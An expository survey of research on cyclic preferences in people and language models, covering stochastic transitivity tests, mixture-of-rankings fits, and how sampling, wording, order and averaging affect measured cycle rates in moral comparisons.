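Elections give some idea of how often majority preferences are cyclic in practice. Researchers extracted 883 three-candidate contests with at least 350 voters each from ranked ballots and found cycles in 0.7% of them. On the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, which hosts online polls, cycles occurred in 17% of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. These polls can have many options, so the percentages aren't rates per triple, but they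 suggest that a small panel gives a poor majority baseline, because a few people can change the majority on a close pair.

### Averaging over people and over types of question

Psychologists often pool answers because each participant supplies so few. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a meta-analysis of reasoning experiments, notes that pooling assumes participants don't differ, and gives Condorcet's paradox as a classic example of what goes wrong when they do. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences* shows that a population in which everyone satisfies one theory of choice can collectively behave as though it satisfied a competing theory. A larger sample doesn't help, because the true pooled proportions can violate a theory that every individual satisfies.

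Pooling can cause the same trouble within one person. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, reported violations of weak stochastic transitivity in a perceptual task and attributed them to a "frequent winner" effect, in which the value people give an option depends on the option beside it. *Reported violations of rationality may be aggregation artifacts*, a reply by Davis-Stober, Park, Brown and Regenwetter, suggested that a model in which each option keeps its own value might explain the data. The aggregation in dispute was across types of trial, not across people. In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al* (2016), Tsetsos and colleagues called this analysis misleading and offered further evidence for their finding.

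Pooling can create violations of this kind, whoever was right about that experiment. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which averaging over two sets of moral scenarios does this.

### A test of seven models

Chawla and colleagues applied this idea to language models. They suspected that a model's cycles might come from several consistent rankings mixed together, as in a vote. To test this, they gave seven open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) every pair from four sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which US city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each version repeatedly.

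They first had to rule out a single ranking with noise. In the models they wanted to exclude, every item has one score, and the respondent compares two scores after adding independent noise to each. If x scores above y and y above z, then x and z are at least as far apart as either neighbouring pair, so noise should reverse that comparison least often. This gives a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Whenever P(xy) and P(yz) are both at least ½,

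P(xz) ≥ the larger of P(xy) and P(yz)

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that P(xz) be at least ½. Chawla and colleagues call the single-score family "random utility models". This family is narrower than the random utility model described earlier, in which the ranking can change from one answer to the next.

For each triple, the test measures how far P(xz) falls below the required level, counting no shortfall as zero, and then averages over all triples. To see how large this average should be under a single ranking, Chawla and colleagues gave each item a Borda count, its average share of wins against the other items. They fitted a curve in which a larger gap in Borda counts never makes the higher-scoring item less likely to win, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The observed shortfall was larger than expected from the simulations, even when they analyzed each combination of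 wording and order separately, so neither pooling over wordings nor a habit of picking the first option accounts for it.

### Failing the test without a cycle

A respondent can violate strong stochastic transitivity without any cycle in their usual answers. Suppose someone judges losing three fingers worse than losing two fingers 99% of the time, and losing two fingers worse than losing the hearing in one ear 90% of the time. They judge losing three fingers worse than losing the hearing 95% of the time. The condition requires this last figure to be at least 99%, the larger of the first two, so they fail it.

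These answers seem reasonable, because three fingers against two is an obvious choice, while fingers against hearing takes some thought. This person passes the high-certainty test and fits the random utility model, and with independent errors would give cycles on only 4.6% of triples. Someone who follows a ranking with probability 0.6 on every pair passes strong stochastic transitivity but gives cycles on 24% of triples.

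People often fail this test too. According to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a review by Rieskamp and others found a lot of evidence that people violate strong stochastic transitivity, but only limited evidence that they violate the weak form. Chawla and colleagues report the test only for models, so their result can't show that models are less consistent than people.

The test can't show how often cycles occur either. GPT-OSS 20B's answers about the athlete, the executive and the old woman form a cycle, but the published statistics count cyclic and non-cyclic shortfalls together. Even the share of triples that fall short is unclear. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations, the paper reports an average of 5.7% in the main text and 42% in an appendix, and doesn't explain the difference.

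### Fitting mixtures of rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five components, each with its own scores for the 50 items. Under this model, the respondent draws a component at random for each answer, according to the components' weights, and then either chooses by that component's scores using the Bradley–Terry formula or flips a coin. The coin flip allows for cases where a language model gives no definite answer.

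To summarise the weights in one number, Chawla and colleagues calculate an effective number of components:

exp(−Σ π ln π)

where π is the weight of each component. Five equal components count as 5. A respondent who relies almost entirely on one counts as about 1, however many others there are.

The table gives this number for the Moral Machine dilemmas and for city populations. The last column is the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity on the Moral Machine, in percentage points beyond what the simulations predict.

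| Respondent | Effective components, Moral Machine | Effective components, city populations | Excess shortfall, Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 (unreliable fit) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| People, pooled | 2.6 | not reported | not reported |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
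| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

A model with more components isn't necessarily more inconsistent. GPT-OSS 20B has nearly four components and the smallest shortfall, while Gemma 3 12B has about two and one of the largest shortfalls. Gemma 4 31B has only one component and still fails the test, which a single Bradley–Terry ranking can't explain. Something besides a mixture must cause this failure. Some pairs may be harder to compare than their scores suggest, as with fingers and hearing. The figure of 4.9 components for DeepSeek-R1 14B is close to the limit of five, and in simulations the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

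The mixture's extra complexity is justified. Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers. The mixture did as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

It is less clear that the components are moral views. Several models also needed more than one component for city populations, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two components and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues accept that the factual components reflect such confusion, but interpret the moral ones as competing systems of value. They also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like extra components, and that nobody has checked the components by other means.

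### What the human components represent

The human answers came from the original Moral Machine website. Chawla and colleagues used dilemmas with one person on each side, described by features such as age, profession and whether they were crossing legally. The pooled votes split into three components:

- 59% of the weight went to a ranking that protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Gemma 4 31B's ranking resembles it, with a correlation of 0.68.
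- 26% went to a ranking that protects doctors, executives and people crossing legally, at the expense of children and pregnant women.
- 15% went to a ranking unrelated to Gemma 4 31B's.

These are shares of comparisons, not of people. Perhaps 59% of people always protect the vulnerable, or perhaps everyone does so 59% of the time. We can't tell which from pooled votes, and the two cases can produce very different cycle rates. If the three rankings in the first example each belonged to a third of the population, nobody would give a cycle. If everyone instead switched between those rankings at random from question to question, like the academic advisor, the pairwise proportions would be the same but a third of the triples would be cyclic.

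The human figure of 2.6 components therefore describes the combined answers of many people. DeepSeek-R1 14B scores 4.9, so its answers are more divided than these combined answers, but we don't know whether they are more divided than a typical person's.

The crowd's majority answers may still contain no cycles. If each component were a strict ranking, the largest would decide every pair because its weight is above half, so the majority answers would follow its ranking. Real components are noisier, so the smaller ones could sometimes change the majority answer on a pair. In a model with five roughly equal components, none has more than half the weight, so cycles in the model's usual answers are more likely.

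### Which human figure to use

The argument for treating a model as one respondent is that people use it that way. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two harms is worse gets one reply, and is affected by the model's inconsistency whether it comes from noise, confusion or a mixture of different rankings. The comparison should then use the full distribution of individual people's cycle rates on the same triples, and report the share of people whose rate is higher than the model's.

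That share can be informative even when the average isn't. In their study of how to end a war, Guzmán and colleagues found that 88% of participants made no violations in at least one of the two versions they answered. A model with no violations in one version would be doing what most people can do, while one with only 10 of a possible 152 would be among the least consistent few.

Treating a model as a sample from a population makes sense if researchers want it to stand in for survey participants. Each conversation then represents one person and should include every question, so that researchers can calculate a cycle rate for each conversation. If the model instead answers each question in a new conversation, it may use a different ranking each time. Its combined answers would then contain cycles that no one in a population with the same mix of rankings would give.

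The comparison needs two human rates, how often one person gives cyclic answers and how often two people disagree, because a model can match the first and miss the second. Gemma 4 31B roughly reproduces the most common human ranking on the Moral Machine but neither of the other two, so a simulated population built from it would leave out about 40% of the human answers. Chawla and colleagues also cite earlier work in which simulated respondents distorted census statistics and reduced differences within groups.

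To test whether the population view fits a particular model, the same pair can be repeated within a conversation and in separate conversations. A model resembles a series of different people if its answers are steady within a conversation but change between conversations, and is closer to one noisy respondent if they change just as often within a conversation. Steady answers within a conversation are weaker evidence than changing ones, however, because a model can copy an earlier answer that is still in its context.

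The pooled-opinion view holds that a model's usual answer is like the result of a vote, because the training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values and many annotators then supply feedback. On this view, researchers should compare the model's cycle rate with the cycle rate of majority answers from a large sample of people. This comparison is also the natural one when researchers have averaged the model's answers over samples and wordings, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

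The majority vote is usually the hardest baseline for a model to beat, because large majorities rarely form cycles. People have different rules and thresholds, so some of their cycles cancel in the vote. Repeated sampling removes a model's random errors, but not the effects of a rule it always follows, such as ignoring small differences in severity. Comparing a model with the majority is fair if the real alternative to the model is a public vote, but not if the claim is that the model judges less consistently than a person does.

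Most claims that models are "less consistent than humans" compare a model with individual people, so they need individual figures. If 500 people average 3 cycles each on 35 triples, their majority has none and a model has 2, the model is more consistent than the average person but less consistent than the majority. When only pooled human votes are available, as with the Moral Machine data here, a researcher can compare the model only with the majority.

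## Differences in how people and models are asked

Researchers usually question people and models differently, so a person and a model can have different cycle rates even if they make the same judgments. A person answers a series of questions in one sitting, usually once each. With a model, researchers often present each pair in a new conversation and may record a probability instead of an answer.

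### Sampled answers and token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. A setting called temperature controls how the procedure picks. At temperature 1 it picks each token with the probability the model assigned, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token.

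Suppose a model leans 55 to 45 on each of the three pairs formed by harms x, y and z. These leanings may agree with a ranking (x over y, y over z, x over z) or form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x). The table shows how often the recorded answers would form a cycle.

| What researchers record for each pair | Leans agree with a ranking | Leans form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 25% | 26% |
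| The more frequent of 25 sampled answers | 21% | 36% |
| The more frequent of 101 sampled answers | 13% | 60% |
| The most probable answer | 0% | 100% |

A person who answers each pair once corresponds to the top row, where both models appear to answer at random. The bottom row shows which answer each model prefers but makes a slight preference look firm. Comparing that row with people's single answers would make one model look far more consistent than people and the other far less, although both are close to indifferent. Temperatures between 0 and 1 exaggerate preferences less. At 0.4, for example, a 55 to 45 preference becomes 62 to 38.

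Researchers who have the token probabilities can calculate the top row without sampling any answers. If the model answers each pair independently, its cycle rate on a triple is

P(xy)P(yz)P(zx) + P(yx)P(zy)P(xz)

This figure is comparable with people's single answers, whereas a pass or failure on weak stochastic transitivity is not.

However, token probabilities can misrepresent a model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this happens: the model may begin with something other than a label, as in "I believe the answer is A", or it may begin with "A" as an ordinary word. Wasson and colleagues labelled their options 1 and 2, and these two tokens received at least 98% of the returned probability on average for every model, which makes the first problem unlikely in their study. But they had to leave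 out Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide token probabilities. Token probabilities were also unavailable for several models in *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables.

### Retesting a model

A model at temperature 0 should give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt. Its flip rate is then zero, so its estimated error rate and noise-implied cycle rate are zero too. Every cycle it gives will recur on every repetition and look systematic. A recurring cycle is evidence of a cyclic preference in a person, but in this model it may only mean that three nearly even leans happened to form a cycle under one wording.

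Sampling at temperature 1 produces little variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put 14 choices between kidney patients to eight models 60 times each. Depending on the model, 0.2% to 6% of answers differed from the model's usual choice. Such a low rate shows that the model strongly favors one answer to that exact prompt, but it might favor the other on a slightly different prompt.

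Paraphrases match human retesting more closely. By the time a person sees a question again, they have answered other questions, and their attention and mood may have changed. In a new conversation, the model has only the prompt, so researchers have to change the prompt to create similar variation. They can reword the question, swap the positions of the harms or use different labels. Researchers also make such changes when they retest people. For example, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong renamed the characters in their dilemmas.

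Suppose a model gives cyclic answers on 3 of 35 triples and repeats them whenever it receives the same prompts. If its answers differ between paraphrases 18% of the time, and all pairs are equally sensitive to wording, the implied error rate is 10%. Changes in wording alone would then produce about 3 cycles on average. Researchers should check whether the original cycles recur under the paraphrases before calling them systematic.

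This calculation assumes independent errors, so each pair needs its own randomly chosen wording. A single wording for the whole set could push many answers in the same direction, for instance towards the option listed first. Chawla and colleagues varied the wording and order of each pair and drew the options' labels at random, which makes their method a useful template. For retesting, researchers would need to keep the answers to each version separate instead of adding up the wins.

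Some paraphrases also change what the question means, and a different answer is then reasonable. Giving people the same paraphrases shows how much of the variation is specific to the model.

### How far wording changes models' verdicts

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts, such as that only the writer was at fault or that nobody was. The researchers then changed the posts or the instructions without changing the underlying conflict.

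| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Minor edits, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view or without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Asking for an explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation | 22.5% |
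| Removing the instructions, so that the model gives free-form advice | 55.0% |

The last three figures come from only 100 unedited posts, each judged by all four models. The 55% is also less certain than the rest because another model sorted the free-form advice into verdicts, and 21% of the responses contained no verdict.

Minor edits probably have a small effect beyond the models' ordinary noise, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the effect to be within it. They cite the 8.3% of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree, but a single new run would differ from the usual verdict on only roughly 3% to 6% of posts.

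Repeating an identical prompt can make a model's answers look more stable than they are. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96% of posts, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions were moved to the system prompt. These percentages don't convert into error rates for pairwise comparisons, because the models chose among five verdicts. The pattern should still carry over, since the models' verdicts changed most often on unclear cases. Changes to the posts reversed 54% of the verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 9% of the verdicts that the other person was at fault.

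Huang (*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, 2026) separated the effects of wording and layout, using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million questions, each in a new conversation. Someone who approves of an action should answer yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?". Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, tended to answer no to both. It was 91 percentage points less likely to favour the option with the better overall consequences when that required a yes than when it required a no. Huang attributes 70 of these points to the word and 21 to its position on the page, although some of this model's answers were unusable.

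Asking which of two harms is worse doesn't require a yes or no, but the order and labels of the options can still affect the answer. In Huang's data, these effects were largest when the model had almost no preference and disappeared when it had a strong one, so in a set of harms they would mostly change answers on close pairs. Wasson and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two scenarios often changed a model's ranking of moral principles.

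Free-form answers can be classified reliably if the prompt asks for a decision. Huang had models state what they would do in their own words, and two other models classified the responses. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the responses, and their classifications agreed 99.3% of the time.

### Reasoning before answering

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Wasson and colleagues turned this off because they needed the probability of the first token, and they leave open whether reasoning would make the models' choices more transitive. People normally think before answering, so a model with reasoning turned off may be the wrong comparison for someone who spent 8 seconds on a question.

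Reasoning reduces some effects of wording but not others. In Huang's study, it reduced Sonnet 4.5's 91-point difference by about 70 points. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the effect of position from 13 points to 2, but the effect of the answer word remained. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 19% of verdicts from four reasoning models still changed, not far below the figures for changed instructions in the table.

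Researchers should report how much reasoning a model actually did, because the reasoning setting can be misleading. With reasoning set to low, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of Huang's questions, and Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1%.

### Memory within a sitting

People who remember their answers can avoid cycles. If someone has said that x is worse than y and y is worse than z, they can work out that x should be worse than z without considering the harms again. Someone who judges three pairs separately, with a 20% chance of error on each, will give a cycle 16% of the time. If the first two answers settle the third and the person infers it from them half the time, the rate falls to 8%. A model that meets each pair in a new conversation can't use its earlier answers in this way.

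Earlier questions can also make answers less consistent. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes as well established the finding that people resolve moral dilemmas differently depending on their order. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in language models, notes that people judge a bad deed as less severe after a worse one. The study presented each dilemma to the models in isolation, so its results don't show whether models do the same.

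To match the conditions of a human survey, Dickerson and colleagues asked each model the 14 kidney questions in the order that people had seen them, and kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. To measure a cycle rate in a similar way, researchers can ask about all 21 pairs of seven harms in one conversation, in random order, and repeat this in many conversations. Asking about each pair in a new conversation better represents separate users who each ask one question. Researchers can report both rates, and the difference between them shows how much the model's earlier answers affect the cycle rate.

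### Ties and forced choices

Suppose a respondent ranks seven harms but can't distinguish harms one or two places apart. If the survey forces a choice, they guess on those pairs and give cyclic answers on an average of 4 of the 35 triples (11%). If the survey offers "equally bad" as an answer, they give no cyclic answers. A study that offered ties to people but forced a model to choose could find cycle rates of 0% for people and 11% for the model, even if their judgments were identical.

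The 0% figure would also be based on a single triple, because only one of the 35 would have three strict answers. Studies that allow ties should therefore report how many triples had no ties, as well as the cycle rate among them.

Even when models are offered the same option as people, they may not use it the same way. Dickerson and colleagues let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People often did so, but models rarely did, and models still rarely chose the option when it instead read "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Wasson and colleagues didn't offer a tie, and Gemini never gave words such as "Both" or "Neither" a probability above 0.074%.

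Even if a model doesn't call a tie, it may not have a firm preference, since its answer may still change with the wording. Researchers can locate ties more directly in people. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) had participants adjust two medical projects until they were equally attractive, and then asked them to choose one.

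### Choosing, matching and rating

People's moral judgments can reverse when only the format of the question changes. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, showed this in six studies with 719 participants. Participants considered two acts, killing one person directly to save many others and killing one person indirectly to save a few. They chose the better act, rated both, or did a matching task, filling in a missing number of lives to make the two acts equally right.

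Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023) presented an earlier version of this work in a poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*. Between killing directly to save 100 people and killing indirectly to save 5, participants favoured the direct killing in an average of 60% of pairs when choosing, but the numbers they gave in the matching task implied this preference in 92%. In a separate study, the figures were 53% for rating and 93% for matching.

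The poster also describes 134 students who did the matching task in one session and either chose or rated in another, about two weeks apart. They favoured the direct killing in 86% of pairs when matching and 53% when choosing or rating, so at least 33% of the answers must have changed. That is more than twice the 12% to 14% of people who switched sides when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their dilemmas in the same format after about a week.

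Similar reversals occur in other moral judgments. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found that people gave more weight to a treatment's effectiveness, relative to quality of life, when matching than when choosing or rating. Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026), in *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, report reversals across the same three formats when people judged how much punishment negligence deserves.

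These studies measured changes in preference, not cycles, so they don't show which format produces the most cycles. But ratings can't produce cycles if each harm receives a single number, because numbers can always be ranked, possibly with ties. A researcher who derived a model's comparisons from its ratings would find a cycle rate of 0% even if the ratings were arbitrary.

Choice and rating gave nearly the same averages in Landy and colleagues' student sample (54% and 52%), but similar averages don't make the two methods interchangeable for counting cycles. In nine experiments, *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) also found that rating acts in isolation on a scale can make people appear to judge a humiliating prank as wrong as a war crime involving murder. This effect disappeared when participants judged each act against an explicit benchmark. A model that rates each harm in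 a new conversation also lacks a benchmark unless the prompt provides one.

### Changing the other options

In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis asked 51 students to choose between rescue plans after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B had a 30% chance of saving 33. Each question also included a third plan that was clearly worse than one of these but not the other. In one version, the third plan had a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which makes A look good by comparison. In the other, it had a 25% chance of saving 33, which makes B look good instead.

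Students switched between A and B in the direction of this attraction effect in about 10% to 15% of such pairs of questions. Switches in the opposite direction were much rarer, so random error doesn't explain most of the effect. Every question had three options, so the experiment shows the effect of changing the third option rather than adding one. Still, combining a person's answers from lists with different third options could create a cycle, even if that person would never give cyclic answers when comparing two options at a time.

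How often models choose extra options also depends on the prompt's wording. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) offered 12 models a compromise and a reframed solution alongside the two original choices. The original prompt included an instruction to consider feasibility and conflict resolution, and all 12 models chose the added options less often when given a neutral prompt without that instruction.

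### What to hold equal

| Condition | To make the comparison equal | If that isn't possible, report |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answer | One sampled answer per pair | Temperature, number of samples and how they were combined, plus the single-answer rate if probabilities are available |
| Context | All pairs in one conversation, in random order | Whether each pair had a new conversation, and the rates for both methods if possible |
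| Retesting | The same paraphrases and changes of position for people and models | Separate flip rates for identical prompts and paraphrases |
| Ties | The same response options | How often each side called a tie, and how many triples had three strict answers |
| Format | A choice between the same two harms | The format on each side, with no cycle rates derived from single ratings |
| Reasoning | Written reasons from both or from neither | The reasoning setting, the amount of reasoning produced, and the rates with and without it |
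| Unusable answers | The same rule for excluding them | The share excluded on each side |

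## Moral comparisons put to both people and models

The study of 28 people asked them to compare violations of seven moral principles. In early 2026, Wasson and colleagues asked five language models the same type of question: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. All 28 people passed the test of weak stochastic transitivity, but only 36 of the models' 60 sets of answers did. Much of this gap could come from differences in how the two studies tested the answers, rather than from models being less consistent than people.

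### Results for the five models

The questions used one-sentence descriptions of moral violations, sorted into six blocks from most to least severe. Each block has one violation of each of the seven principles, which makes 21 pairs. The five models answered every pair in both orders, without reasoning. A set is one model's 21 choice probabilities for one block in one order, so there are 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 sets.

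| Model | Weak stochastic transitivity (of 12 sets) | High-certainty test | Random utility model | Cyclic triples (of 420) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 (0.5%) |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 (1.0%) |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 (2.1%) |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 (2.4%) |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 (3.3%) |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 (1.9%) |

The last column counts the triples that Wasson and colleagues list as breaking weak stochastic transitivity. A set fails if any of its 35 triples is cyclic, and 15 of the 24 failed sets had exactly one. So 40% of the sets failed even though fewer than 2% of the triples were cyclic.

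The 1.9% is the rate of cycles in each model's more probable answers, which leaves out most of the random variation found in a person's single answers. It is therefore not comparable with the 7% to 12% of triples on which people gave cycles when they answered each question about health and money once. The models' rate could be much higher if it were based on single answers too. Anyone can calculate that rate from the 60 sets of probabilities, all of which the researchers published.

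The random utility test was harder for the models to pass than weak stochastic transitivity, partly because it doesn't allow for occasional mistakes. At least three of the eight sets that passed the high-certainty test failed random utility.

Most of the cycles disappeared when the two violations in each pair swapped places, but four remained. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had a cycle in both orders on the same three violations from the second block: a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says he would never buy an American product. Llama 4 had the other two cycles, on different triples. These four are the best candidates for cyclic preferences in the data, though they may still depend on the wording.

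### When the two violations swap places

Reversing the order changed a model's ranking, or the list of cyclic triples, in 26 of 30 cases (87%). A single changed answer is usually enough to do this, so the rate can be high even when few answers change. A person who changed 10% of their answers on a second pass would have an 89% chance of changing at least one of 21 answers. People who chose between kidney patients changed more than 10% of their answers on contested pairs.

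The number of answers that changed between the two orders is more informative. In 14 cases, a model passed weak stochastic transitivity in both orders, so we can compare its two complete rankings and count how many of the 21 answers changed.

| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Changed answers in each block (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
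| Grok | 2 | 18, 20 |
| Gemini | 2 | 17, 20 |
| Llama 4 | 1 | 20 |

If the answer changes when the violations swap places, the model has chosen the same label, "1" or "2", both times. In these blocks, the order therefore determined about 4% of GPT-5.2's answers and 11% of DeepSeek's, but 90% of the other three models' answers, which is far more than random error could explain.

When Grok answered the first block in one order, it ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the worst violation and an American ambassador who jokes about the stupidity of Americans as the least bad. In the other order, it ranked the ambassador worst and the husband least bad, and these answers passed all three tests of transitivity.

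Those five blocks supply 10 of the 17 passes by Grok, Gemini and Llama 4, so the number of passes overstates how consistently these models judge the harms themselves. Order also affects people's moral judgments, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether it affects models more. But a swap that changes 17 to 20 of 21 answers has a far larger effect than the studies of repeated moral questions found in people.

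Part of the effect may come from reading the model's choice from its first token. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared models' first-token choices with their written answers to opinion-survey questions, shuffling the options ten times. The written answers were more consistent in five of the six models. But those models are old, and the newer ones gave nearly all their probability to the two labels.

### Why 28 out of 28 does not compare with 36 out of 60

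The human study tested whether sampling error could explain a person's violations of transitivity. In their 2011 review, Regenwetter and colleagues wrote that any claim of a violation needs "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt". The model study used exact probabilities, so it did not have to allow for sampling error. A model could therefore fail because of a 50.1% preference in the wrong direction, while a person with the same preference would almost certainly pass.

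Many people with transitive preferences would fail the stricter check. Suppose someone has a single ranking of seven harms, follows it 70% of the time on every pair, and answers each pair 15 times. Their more frequent answer would contradict the ranking on about 5% of pairs. A contradiction between two neighbours in the ranking only swaps their places, but a contradiction on any of the other 15 of the 21 pairs nearly always creates a cycle. The chance of at least one contradiction among those 15 is 54%, so about half of such people would fail, compared with 40% of the models' sets.

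The same problem affects random utility. Someone who chooses x over y with probability 0.98, y over z with probability 0.98, and x over z with probability 0.96 barely satisfies the model. If they answer each pair 20 times, there is a 25% chance that they always choose x over y and y over z but choose z over x at least once. Their raw proportions would then violate the triangle inequality.

The human study also probably pooled answers to different scenarios. Wasson and colleagues cite it as an example of aggregation, and one of them, Brittney Currie, co-wrote it, but they don't say exactly what it combined. By contrast, each of the models' 60 sets contains one group of scenarios in one order.

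### What averaging does to the models' results

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. Four of the five models then passed the tests for both weak stochastic transitivity and random utility, including Gemini, which had failed random utility on all 12 sets. None passed the high-certainty test, which also fitted the human answers poorly. The four models that passed the first two tests all ranked violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad, as most of the 28 people did.

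If the human answers were pooled in a similar way, the fairer comparison is between 28 out of 28 people passing and 4 out of 5 models passing. This is very weak evidence of a difference, because if people and models were equally likely to fail, the one failure among these 33 respondents would be a model's 15% of the time.

People and models may also agree on the top and bottom of the ranking because they responded to how severe each example was rather than to the principle behind it. In every block, the people who originally rated the scenarios gave the physical-care violation a higher severity score than the loyalty violation. The same differences in severity make many of the triples easy for both people and models.

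Averaging can increase cycles as well as reduce them. Llama 4's averaged answers had 11 cyclic triples out of 35 (31%), compared with 3.3% in its separate sets. Averaging two nearly opposite rankings gives probabilities close to one half, so small differences decide which answer counts as preferred, and the cycle rate should be near the 25% that coin flips give. These averages might well pass a test that allowed for sampling error, because they would be hard to distinguish from indifference.

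Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging creates a ranking that matches none of a model's separate sets. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block. Someone who saw only the averages would think that Grok had a stable moral ranking and would not know that swapping the two violations could reverse it.

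### Testing models with the methods used for people

In an earlier study from the same research group, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) treated models' answers like human data. They tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of gambles from experiments on people, including Tversky's. They wrote each question in six formats and collected 20 answers per pair, 10 in each order.

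They then calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one choice model predicts the data than another. They counted a violation only if a model that allows any pattern of choices predicted the answers at least 3.16 times better than the transitive one. Weak stochastic transitivity failed in 1 of 300 tests and random utility in 10 of 300.

These failure rates of 0.3% and 3.3% are far lower than the 40% and 78% in the moral study. The method probably explains a good part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the language models and questions were also different and five gambles give only 10 triples in which to find a cycle.

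The low failure rates don't show that the Llama models had sensible preferences. A model that always picked the first gamble would also pass both tests, because combining the two orders would give each gamble in a pair 10 choices out of 20. All 11 violations came from versions fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, 7 of them from one small Llama 3 model. Song and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may be responsible. Another possibility is that the untuned versions had weaker preferences, which make cycles harder to detect.

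### Do larger models give fewer cycles?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of a cycle falls sharply as models become more capable, measured by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models were also more decisive, which alone would reduce cycles. Small models may therefore have had more cycles because they were undecided or chose options by their position, rather than because their preferences were cyclic.

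Many of the comparisons were also easy. The 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and few people would give cyclic answers when comparing those three.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) tested the claim about scale by making the comparisons harder. They took 100 outcomes from the same collection and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. The versions of "a human is happy for ten minutes", for example, range from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. They compared all seven versions, including the original, with each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers ordinary happiness to some other outcome should also prefer intense happiness to that outcome.

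Models ranked the seven versions with an average accuracy of 97% when comparing them directly. But their probability of choosing a version over the unrelated outcome rose or stayed the same at every step in only 59.5% of cases. In an example on the website for *Incoherent Values?*, the model GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared a human's happiness with saving an alligator from death. It became less likely to choose the human's happiness when that rose from mild to ordinary.

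The other 40.5% is not a cycle rate, because most ways of failing don't require a cycle. For example, a model fails if it chooses one version over the unrelated outcome 95% of the time and the next, better version only 90% of the time. It still prefers both versions to the unrelated outcome, whereas a cycle would require it to prefer the unrelated outcome to the better version.

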